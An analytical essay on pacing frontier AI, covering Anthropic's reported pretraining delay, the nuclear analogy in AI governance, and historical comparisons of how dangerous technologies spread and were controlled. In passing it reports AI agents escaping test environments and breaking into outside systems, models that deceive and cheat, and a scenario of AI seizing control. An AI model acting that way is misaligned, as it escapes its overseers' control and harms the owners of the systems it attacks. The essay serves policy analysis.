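A hurried repair can crash the computers it is meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. With thousands of flaws to fix, rushed repairs could make the transition more tumultuous.

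So far the attacks look less alarming. VulnCheck traced 442 cataloged flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this as evidence that a new ability does not immediately cause widespread harm. But it is weak evidence of safety, because spies try to hide which flaws they use, and attackers with GLM-5.3 may find flaws that are not on Anthropic's list.

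### From restricted access to slower development

By September Amodei had changed his mind about speed. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that progress had become much faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that during the year, AI agents at more than one company had escaped from test environments and broken into outside computer systems.

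He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma. By 2026 researchers knew more about what to fix than they had in 2023, but the companies were also in a much more expensive race.

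The essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law hindered this. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be checked.

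On November 30, in Part 2, Amodei proposed federal legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and could last longer if safety work fell behind. No particular incident had caused it. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

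Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, but overall progress slows by much less if other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

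The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new model. The AI Futures Project compared it with the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

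These are medians from a very uncertain model, and Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment. A pause in training can also help in a way that the delay estimates do not measure. Anthropic said it would use the time partly to protect its model weights. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, the gap between first and wider access could close very quickly, so better security could protect far more than two or three days of that gap.

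Critics think Anthropic's business interests distort its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is racing to build superintelligence while asking for a slower race. He says its success encourages others to race, and he considers even its own safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, but argues that a leading company can do more to make careful practices normal, and that Anthropic has given up revenue for safety several times.

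In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to the next stage of their training anyway. Another reader replied that such a public deception would be risky because an employee could expose it.

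Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement, raising $81 billion. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay. The rise does not prove a commercial motive, since share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The outside evaluators could help settle the question of motive if Anthropic let them publish what its computers were doing during the six weeks. The motive would also be clearer if the company extended the delay in January while its competitors went ahead.

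### The dates so far

AI needs two sets of dates, because people had been using chatbots for more than three years before a model could build complex cyberattacks by itself.

| | AI chatbots | AI that builds complex computer attacks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | November 2022, ChatGPT | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| First serious harm | Disputed; families have blamed chatbots for suicides in lawsuits since 2024 | None clearly established |
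| Spread beyond the first holder | By March 2023 | April 2026 to OpenAI; August 2026 as open weights |
| First binding rule | 2023 in China | August 2025 in the European Union |
| Lasting fall in harm | None yet | Too early to measure |

The European rule came eight months before Mythos Preview. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks, but does not prohibit them from publishing a model's weights.

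## Whether the nuclear age is a guide to AI

American officials often compare the AI race with the building of the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want to restrain AI also use the comparison. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

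People use the nuclear analogy to explain why companies and governments behave as they do, to predict what will happen, or to justify a policy. The analogy can explain behavior even if the two technologies differ greatly, but justifying a policy requires a closer match, because a policy that worked for uranium will work for AI only if the reasons for its success also hold for AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of this research does not depend on the two technologies being closely similar, in reply to the usual objection that they are too different. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, study failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite bold old proposals to show that equally bold new ones deserve a hearing. The defense is reasonable when the analogy is used to explain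 or to predict some kinds of failure. The analogy is weak as a justification for new proposals, because a serious proposal from 1946 may still have been a bad one.

### Explaining the race

Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, modeled AI competition as a mixture of an arms race, in which each side fears the other, and a patent race, in which the winner takes most of the reward. They found that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. Spending on safety can even increase the risk if it makes developers willing to release immature systems sooner.

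A race is most dangerous when coming second is a disaster. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the bomb was unusual in this respect. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, as engines and electricity did. On this view, a country with the second-best models has much less to fear than a country that was second to get the bomb.

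The contrast is overstated for the early nuclear years. The Soviet Union's first bombs did not make it America's equal, and its inferiority helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a case where the owner could get past an enemy's cyber defenses and disable its command systems. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but a government that believes it to be possible has the same reason to race or to strike first.

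Money is a bigger problem for the analogy. In the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the American plutonium plant for its costs plus one dollar. AI companies, by contrast, have investors to repay. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In his Chinese-language column for Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), he adds that the threat from AI grew out of the private business of search engines and advertising.

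The figures support Tooze. The bomb project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, compares AI spending with the railroad boom of the 1870s, when private investors put in about 2% to 3% of GDP. That boom ended in the panic of 1873 and a long depression.

Tooze's contrast works best for the war years. By 1961 the arms industry had grown so large that President Eisenhower used his farewell address to warn of its influence. Investors may tolerate some restraint, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, but that is little evidence of how they would react to a long halt. Nuclear concepts can still help explain the rivalry between the United States and China, though they leave out much of what drives AI companies.

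### Who decides, and what counts as safe

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. Gibbons compares this with the power of people such as Altman and Amodei to release a model. Releasing a model doesn't itself kill anyone, but other people may use it to do great harm. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polls Gibbons cites, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Gibbons finds similar unease about the heads of AI companies and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers.

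The comparison with a nuclear launch order fits some AI releases better than others. A company that runs a closed model can withdraw it or block a user, so releasing it is less final than ordering a launch. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but it is more like giving weapons away than firing them, and no government has offered nuclear weapons to everyone. A chief executive also has less control over the outcome than a president does, because a rival may release a similar model a few weeks later.

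Safety has a more exact meaning for nuclear weapons than for AI. Since 1968 American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI models in military systems should also have to meet established risk thresholds, and warns of a race to the bottom if they do not. Hatz describes a related 2024 proposal by Akash Wasil and co-authors to borrow a principle from nuclear power regulation and make AI developers show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance.

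It is hard to show that an AI model meets the nuclear safety standard. Engineers can measure how often a switch fails and calculate the chance that several fail together. Nobody can yet calculate an AI model's chance of failure this way, because even its developers do not know exactly how it produces its behavior. The nuclear standard is a good example of what a safety claim should look like, but AI developers will need different methods to support such a claim.

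### Predicting leaks, warnings and treaties

Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project. From his 2022 study of the bomb project, Toby Ord concluded, in Hatz's summary, that secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind, so researchers should not leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. His prediction about rivals has held up well. In 2026 OpenAI followed Mythos Preview with a comparable model only sixteen days later. Spies probably had little to do with it, so Ord may have been right for a different reason.

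The atomic scientists' warnings are a less encouraging precedent. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on chain reactions secret before the bomb existed, but Katja Grace judges that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. In July 1945 seventy of the project's scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition apparently never reached Truman. According to Common Dreams, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned from the project on ethical grounds. AI researchers can at least speak publicly, and more than a thousand people at leading companies have signed a letter calling for slower development.

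Chatham House argued in March 2026 that it would take a major crisis to bring about global coordination on AI. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, thinks even this is too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%, but fears that companies would keep competing for profit afterward, and the United States and China for power. His estimate is hard to test because he sets no deadline and does not say how bad the disaster has to be.

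The nuclear record supports his pessimism. The Baruch Plan, proposed after Hiroshima, failed. The superpowers reached their first arms agreements only in 1963, after the Cuban crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. In another study Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

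So the kind of AI disaster may matter more than its size. One that hurt a single country, or that one government blamed on another, would probably increase distrust. If American and Chinese systems both escaped their makers' control, the two governments would share a danger, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. But they might have little time to act on it. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* points out that a stable peace can take decades to establish, while an open-weight rival to Mythos Preview took less than five months to appear.

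Tooze distrusts historical prediction more generally. He argues that people who feel uncertain pick a story from the past with a reassuring end, often without stating that end. The Allies defeated fascism, for example, and the superpowers managed the arms race. People talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. Survivorship bias is a reason to take his argument seriously, because every precedent for a danger that could kill everyone is one that humanity survived, perhaps by luck. But some nuclear analogies are not reassuring, as the title of Garton Ash's essay shows.

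The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, considers history "pretty much dead" as a guide because no earlier invention, from fire to the internet, had the potential to replace humans altogether. He turns to science fiction instead.

A month later, in *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) mocked the sudden agreement among AI executives that they should slow down. In his view, rational decisions become unlikely once everyone is talking about a problem. He still took the danger seriously because of what recent models had done in pursuit of their objectives. He also asked five chatbots for the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, though a chatbot's guess is poor evidence. Four gave figures of about 10% or less, and the fifth only described the range of researchers' opinions. Ferguson overstated these answers when he wrote that they ranged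 from below 10% to above 50%.

The point about replacement is much stronger. Bombs do not pursue objectives, so eighty years of living with them have taught people very little about controlling machines that do. But the people competing to build AI are still politicians, officers and executives, and history is a reasonable guide to how they behave. Ferguson also relies on history when he warns of the next 9/11, the next financial crisis and perhaps the next world war.

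### Justifying a policy

The Manhattan Project is a poor argument for racing to build AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that such comparisons make restraining companies look unpatriotic. The comparisons also leave out that the United States started the project largely because it feared a German bomb, and that by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else continued. Some American officers later leaned toward preventive war because they feared losing the lead the bomb had given the United States.

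Nonproliferation is a more serious proposal, but Horowitz and Kahn have a strong argument against copying it. They describe the nuclear rules as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear materials for energy and refuse them to countries that want weapons. A cartel has to control something nobody can get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest in AI, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

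Advanced chips resemble bomb material in how hard they are to produce. The bottleneck for the bomb was the factories rather than the ore, and factories for advanced chips are also few and expensive. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls both technologies' dependence on finite physical inputs a fortunate similarity, although it recommends norms of responsible behavior over trying to lock AI down.

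The important difference is that a country needs more uranium or plutonium to build a second bomb, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Hatz notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, accept that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel. A chip agreement could therefore limit who trains the most capable models, but it could not stop a model from spreading once its developer had published the weights.

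Horowitz and Kahn would rather regulate AI where people use it, through organizations such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This makes sense for most uses, because a medical device and a lending program fail in different ways and regulators already understand both fields. But this approach would not have dealt with Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability threatened hospitals, banks and power companies at once, since a hospital regulator cannot stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

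Horowitz and Kahn also point out that physics PhDs can help a country get terrible weapons, yet governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons. But a PhD takes years to earn, and a graduate, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied. AI therefore needs rules for developers as well as rules for each sector. Nuclear power is a useful precedent because private companies in the United States run reactors under licenses from a specialized federal regulator.

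LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. National law did come first for the bomb, with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. But that law cut off cooperation with Britain, so domestic regulation can make a later international agreement harder.

Agreements on other technologies are also useful guides to inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares the purpose, powers, organization and known violations of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. It recommends strong verification, incentives to join and ways of adapting to new technology. Its cases include failures, such as the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which makes its lessons more reliable. However, the comparison cannot separate the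 effect of inspectors from the fact that missiles are easier to count than microbes. AI resembles both kinds of weapon, because inspectors could count the chips in a data center but might never find a hidden copy of a model.

A small disagreement about inspection can block a treaty. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens a set of warnings about AI with this dispute. The two governments never agreed on a number, which is why the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests. An AI treaty could likewise cover only what governments can check, such as the largest training runs, which need data centers too big to hide easily. But it would cover fewer of the dangerous models as training gets cheaper.

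## The cases compared: speed, diffusion and control

The seven technologies, including bombs and AI models, differ in how fast they spread, how far anyone can control them and who does the harm. The table below lists the dates for each, with two sets where a technology caused two quite different dangers.

| | First working use | First serious harm | Spread beyond the first holder | First binding rule | Lasting fall in harm |
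|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1807 | 1816 | 1809 | 1826 | Explosions per mile from the 1830s; sharp drop in 1853 |
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1875, by deliberate misuse | 1868 | 1869 | Bombings after 1885 in Britain, after 1920 in the US |
| Poison gas | April 1915 | April 1915 | September 1915 | 1899 | After 1918, with relapses |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1949 | 1946 | Fallout after 1963; listed US accidents after 1968; no date for war |
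| Biology: weapons | 1940 | 1940 | 1940s | 1925 | After 1945 for use in war |
| Biology: recombinant DNA | 1972 | None established | By 1974 | 1976 | No harm to measure |
| Computer attacks: worms | 1988 | 1999 or 2000 | 1989 | 1986 | After 2004, with a relapse in 2017 |
| Computer attacks: state sabotage | By 2009 | 2009 or 2010 | 2012 | No dedicated treaty | None yet |
| AI: chatbots | 2022 | Disputed | 2023 | 2023 | None yet |
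| AI: building computer attacks | April 2026 | None clearly established | April 2026 | 2025 | Too early to judge |

The rules came surprisingly early. Serious harm clearly came before any binding rule only for boilers, nuclear weapons and sabotage by states, which still has no treaty of its own. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that the early years are dangerous because law is late. But most of the early rules were weak or aimed at something else. The dynamite rules, for example, were aimed at accidents.

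The similar delays between the first rule and the lasting fall in harm are probably an accident of which dates go into the table. The delay was 16 years for dynamite in Britain, 17 for nuclear fallout, 18 for worms, 19 for gas, 20 for biological weapons and 27 for boilers. Dating the fall for boilers to the 1830s, when explosions per mile were already declining, cuts that delay to a few years. In the United States, bombings declined about fifty years before lasting federal controls on explosives.

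Computer worms fit the claim of a dangerous interval best. Losses rose, then fell as users installed defenses, and when losses rose again in 2017 they were much smaller relative to the number of Internet users. Boilers also fit, although yearly deaths kept rising long after travel began to get safer per mile. Poison gas fits only in wars between well-armed states, because armies kept using it against people who had no masks.

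Dynamite is a less certain case. Bombings rose and fell, but at different times in different countries. Counting only bombings also leaves out the military explosives that followed. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The industrialisation of war* traces how high explosives developed by Nobel and others, first used in mining, led to better explosives for guns and artillery in the late nineteenth century. Those weapons killed far more people in the First World War than dynamite bombings ever had.

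Nuclear fallout and accidents rose and then fell, but nobody can yet say the same of the risk of nuclear war. Recombinant DNA has caused no established harm, so there is no dangerous interval to find. Sabotage by states has not declined, and it is too early to judge biological terrorism or AI. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular harm has a dangerous interval than whether a technology does.

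### How fast technologies spread

The time from a technology's first use until a second party had it did not shrink steadily across these cases. It was five months for poison gas, long before computers, then four years for the atomic bomb and eleven months for worms. AI was the fastest, with OpenAI matching Claude Mythos Preview in sixteen days. But seven technologies are too few to show a trend.

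Economists have measured the spread of ordinary technologies across many more cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there. Often nobody recorded the year of adoption, so they inferred it from how use grew afterwards. Use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country whose use is still rising steeply probably adopted it recently.

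For steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn's method counts from an American steamboat patent of 1788 and puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates describe a typical path of growth, so they need not match the first ship in each country. In nearly a third of cases, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results.

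The average lag in the remaining cases was 47 years, and the median was 35. Newer technologies reached countries sooner after they were invented, with the lag falling by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so neither computers nor postwar globalization started it.

A newer study, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and green energy. It finds an average lag of 41 years:

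| Technology | Starting date used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar power and electric cars show that recent inventions do not always spread quickly. The starting dates are also debatable. The electric car's date is that of a General Motors prototype, although people drove electric cars in the nineteenth century. For mobile networks, the data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The study's only technologies from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, so they provide little evidence of how fast other recent inventions spread.

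The gap between early and late adopters may matter more for safety than the average adoption time. In the study by Fink and colleagues, the quickest tenth of countries adopted the telephone within about a year of its invention, and the slowest tenth took at least 92 years. For the Internet, the quickest tenth also took about a year, but the slowest tenth took at least nine. Late adopters therefore had much less time to observe other countries' mistakes with the Internet than with the telephone.

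Neither study covers weapons, and both mainly cover technologies that many countries eventually wanted and could get. The atomic bomb would not fit the trend, since only nine states have it more than eighty years after its invention. The general speedup is therefore a better guide to how fast software and consumer goods spread than to how fast anything that needs a scarce material does.

### Harris's ranking

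In *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of her 2016 volume with Acton and Lin, Elisa Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest for governments to control, followed by biology and then information technology.

The ranking depends first on materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Harris counts 15 countries with plants to make them and fewer than ten that supply the technology. In biology, a group of exporting countries controls exports of more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Most computer attacks need no special materials. Governments also dominate nuclear technology, while companies, universities and individuals do most of the work in biology and computing. Nuclear technology has few civilian uses, biology has many, and information technology has almost unlimited ones.

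Harris lists 27 kinds of control, from treaties to codes of conduct, and notes which exist for each technology. Her examples cover 25 for biology, 22 for nuclear technology (one only partial) and five for information technology. Biology has the most controls but lacks international inspection of national activities, which nuclear technology has, so the number of controls is a poor guide to how well they work.

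According to Harris, governments rarely accept limits on a technology unless the stakes are high, and so far the risk to human lives has mattered most. Countries without the technology also want something in return for giving up its military use, such as the peaceful nuclear power offered under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2016 she knew of no one killed directly by a computer attack, and the United States and other countries wanted to keep the option of using such attacks.

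By her criteria, a finished AI model belongs with information technology. *Double or Nothing?* (2020), a University of Maryland working paper, makes the same point about AI and other new technologies, which are mostly developed by private firms and travel easily in digital form. But training the most capable models requires scarce chips, which makes it closer to nuclear technology. Harris's argument about stakes suggests that governments would also become more willing to accept limits if AI began to kill people on a large scale.

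### Tucker's framework

Jonathan Tucker wanted a method that officials could apply to a new technology before anyone had misused it. In a 2012 book, Tucker and his contributors rated 14 technologies in biology and chemistry as high, medium or low on two questions. One was how great the risk of misuse was, judged by how easily people could get the technology and misuse it, how much harm they could do, and how soon. The other was how well governments and others could control it, judged by five features:

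- Embodiment is whether the technology consists mainly of equipment or of information.
- Maturity is how far its development has gone.
- Convergence is how many scientific fields it combines.
- Rate of advance is how quickly it is improving.
- International diffusion is how widely it has spread.

Only the chemical microprocess device, a miniature reactor that makes chemicals in very small channels, rated high on both risk and controllability. Such devices could hide chemical weapons production in a small space, but they are physical products that a government can regulate. Tucker therefore made them the top priority. Five other technologies, including viral genome synthesis, came next with a mix of high and medium ratings.

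Arms control specialist Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, praises the book's rigor but points out that its ratings are subjective, since equally good experts might have set different priorities. The framework also assumes that someone will want to misuse each technology, although misuse depends heavily on people's choices. In one of the book's case studies, an insecticide became the basis of a nerve agent only because officials and companies deliberately passed it to the military.

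Some features are also hard to rate. In *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, Sprinkle recounts that one contributor objected to separating equipment from information, because DNA is a physical substance that also carries information. AI raises a similar problem, since a data center is equipment but the model it produces is information.

Most of Tucker's features suggest that AI in 2026 is hard to control. Models improve very quickly, and open-weight versions follow the best closed ones within months. AI is also becoming part of many other fields, including biology. Maturity is harder to judge, because hundreds of millions of people already use the products but the underlying technology is still changing. Only the equipment for training the largest models clearly makes control easier. Tucker's framework leads to a more pessimistic view of the training stage than Harris's does, because Tucker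 counts speed against control and Harris gives it little weight.

### Telling military and civilian uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) addresses the narrower question of when rival states can agree to limit a weapon. It starts from the problem that each side has to see enough to catch the other cheating, but neither wants inspectors to learn secrets that would help its rival in a war.

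Inspectors need to see more when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Inspections also give away more when the technology is built deeply into the armed forces and the economy. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, whereas one who examines widely used software might find weaknesses in many other systems.

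Vaynman and Volpe tested this on every type of weapon or weapon-carrying vehicle that they could identify as having been in state use in the modern era, instead of choosing examples. They combined existing lists of technologies and checked them against the texts of arms agreements from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, so there were 29 cases in all:

| | Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
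|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Both led to agreements | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Three led to agreements, with narrow limits or close inspection |
| Many uses | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many led to agreements, with limited inspections or none | 5 cases, including computer attacks and modern biology. Only the Biological Weapons Convention resulted, and it has no inspectors |

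The cases that changed over time are the best evidence, because the two governments stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles, unlike space rockets, were in underground silos, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles without on-site inspections.

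Space technology became harder to control as it developed. Early satellites had few uses, and American officials thought they could recognize one that carried a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to damage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and at one point Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

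Vaynman and Volpe's study is careful, but it cannot fully separate the effects of technology from those of politics. The superpowers also had more equal arsenals in the 1970s than in 1964, which made both more willing to limit missiles. The ratings of the technologies are Vaynman and Volpe's own, and two of the four groups contain very few cases.

They expect international limits on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Telling military systems from civilian ones may require examining how they work, which could expose secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that states limit how others use AI instead of what AI they own. But governments could then respond only after someone had broken the rule, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

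A treaty on the largest training runs, whatever their purpose, might avoid part of the problem because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 took the same approach by proposing to treat any dangerous plant under national control as a violation. Inspectors would still have to enter or monitor data centers that hold many commercial and military secrets, so the fear of spying would remain.

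Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components such as computer chips. They would have rated chips as widely used and their military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart. Since no treaty limits chips, including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. Chips seem to be the most controllable part of AI under Harris's factors, but a poor subject for a treaty under Vaynman and Volpe's. Both can be right, because a few supplier countries can restrict exports without their rivals' consent, but a treaty needs both sides to agree.

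| | Training the largest models | A model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's factors | Fairly controllable, because few firms supply the chips | Among the hardest things to control |
| Tucker's features | Mixed, because the equipment is physical but progress is fast | Very hard to control |
| Vaynman and Volpe's test | Hard for rivals to limit by treaty, unless the limit ignores purpose | Almost impossible to limit by treaty |

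None of the three factors (speed, diffusion and control) predicts which dangers will decline. Nuclear technology is the easiest to control, but the risk of nuclear war has no clear end date. Nobody could keep attack programs from spreading, yet major computer worms became less damaging because people repaired their software. Controlling access can reduce harm, but better defenses can sometimes reduce it without such control.

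### Old weapons that go on killing

The historian David Edgerton thinks people pay far too much attention to new inventions, and in *Killing*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, he applies this to the worst crimes of the twentieth century (Edgerton, 2008). In the Holocaust, small German squads and their local helpers shot around 1.3 million Jews, and about 2 million people died in four camps that used engine exhaust. Hunger also killed a great many people. Yet people picture the Holocaust as industrial killing with a special gas at Auschwitz, where about a million people died.

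Old methods can also come back. The guillotine dates from the French Revolution, but German courts under the Nazis had about 10,000 people executed, many of them by guillotine, compared with a handful a year before Nazi rule. Shapin's *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology* gives Edgerton's example of Germany's V-2 rocket, an advanced weapon that did much less than people imagine. More people died making it than were killed by its strikes. According to a review in Strange Horizons, Edgerton holds that artillery and infantry do nearly all the killing in war.

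Edgerton's evidence refutes the idea that new technologies cause most harm, but the claim of a dangerous interval compares a technology with its own later record. His evidence is still a serious problem for that claim, because the guillotine killed the most Germans about 150 years after its invention. The government and its aims had changed, and experience makes a tool safer only if its users are trying to avoid harm.

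Past deaths are also a poor measure of the danger from a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day. Rifles have killed far more people than nuclear weapons, but a rifle could not end a civilization. A government should worry about old weapons if it wants to save the most lives in an ordinary year, but it has good reason to watch new ones if it wants to prevent the largest possible disaster.

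### The choice of cases

Most of the seven technologies are in the table because they did harm or people feared they would. Choosing cases this way can make a dangerous interval appear where none exists. If 100 technologies each had a constant 10% chance of a disaster in any decade, about ten would have one in their first decade. A historian who studied only those ten would find about one disaster in the second decade and might conclude that the danger had fallen by 90%, although it had not changed.

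This could explain part of the apparent decline after a few famous bombings, but not the decline in steamboat boiler explosions. The boiler data cover hundreds of explosions over more than three decades, and the rate per mile kept falling. Luck does not usually produce such a long and steady decline. Horowitz's finding that new nuclear states have more escalating disputes than experienced ones is also less exposed to this bias, because he compared nuclear states in general instead of a few that had early crises.

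People feared recombinant DNA before it had hurt anyone, much as they now fear AI that can build computer attacks. The harm from recombinant DNA never came. A fair comparison for AI would therefore include other feared technologies that turned out to be fairly harmless, most of which are missing from histories of disaster.

A better test would begin with a complete list, as Vaynman and Volpe did for weapons, and look up the five dates for every technology on it. Comin and Hobijn's data could be a starting point for civilian technologies, since they cover telegraphs and medical scanners as well as cars and aircraft. Many technologies would probably have no date for serious harm.

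### Only survivors can write history

No table of past cases can include a war or an engineered disease that killed everyone, however likely one once was, because nobody would be left to record it.

However, most of the harms in these cases, such as boiler explosions and computer worms, were far too small to kill everyone who could have recorded them. Smaller disasters also offer some evidence about larger ones. If nuclear weapons had a 4% chance each year of destroying at least one city, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without losing one would be less than 4%. Most such disasters would have left many survivors, so their absence is evidence that the annual risk was lower than 4%, though it doesn't rule out a risk of 1%.

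This answer works less well for dangers that have no small version. Mirror-image bacteria that escaped into the wild might keep spreading, and an AI system that took control might leave people no chance to learn from the mistake. We can infer much less about such dangers from a lack of past accidents, because there may be no minor accidents before the major one.

### Dangers that return

A danger can also return when the technology changes. Mustard gas made gas warfare more dangerous again in 1917, after soldiers had good masks. Biology may be going through a similar change. ORF Middle East's *From Satellites to Synthetic Biology* lists DNA synthesis, mirror biology, AI and home laboratories among the developments that have increased the risk of misuse. *80 questions for UK biological security* adds laboratories' growing dependence on computers that intruders might attack.

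The claim that each major change starts a new dangerous interval can be tested only if people decide what counts as new before they look at the harm. Otherwise, every later rise in harm could be counted as a new interval, and no evidence could disprove the claim. A reasonable rule is that a new interval starts when existing defenses stop working. By this rule, mustard gas started one because a mask could not protect a soldier's skin. The WannaCry attack of 2017 did not, because Microsoft's patch protected those who had installed it.

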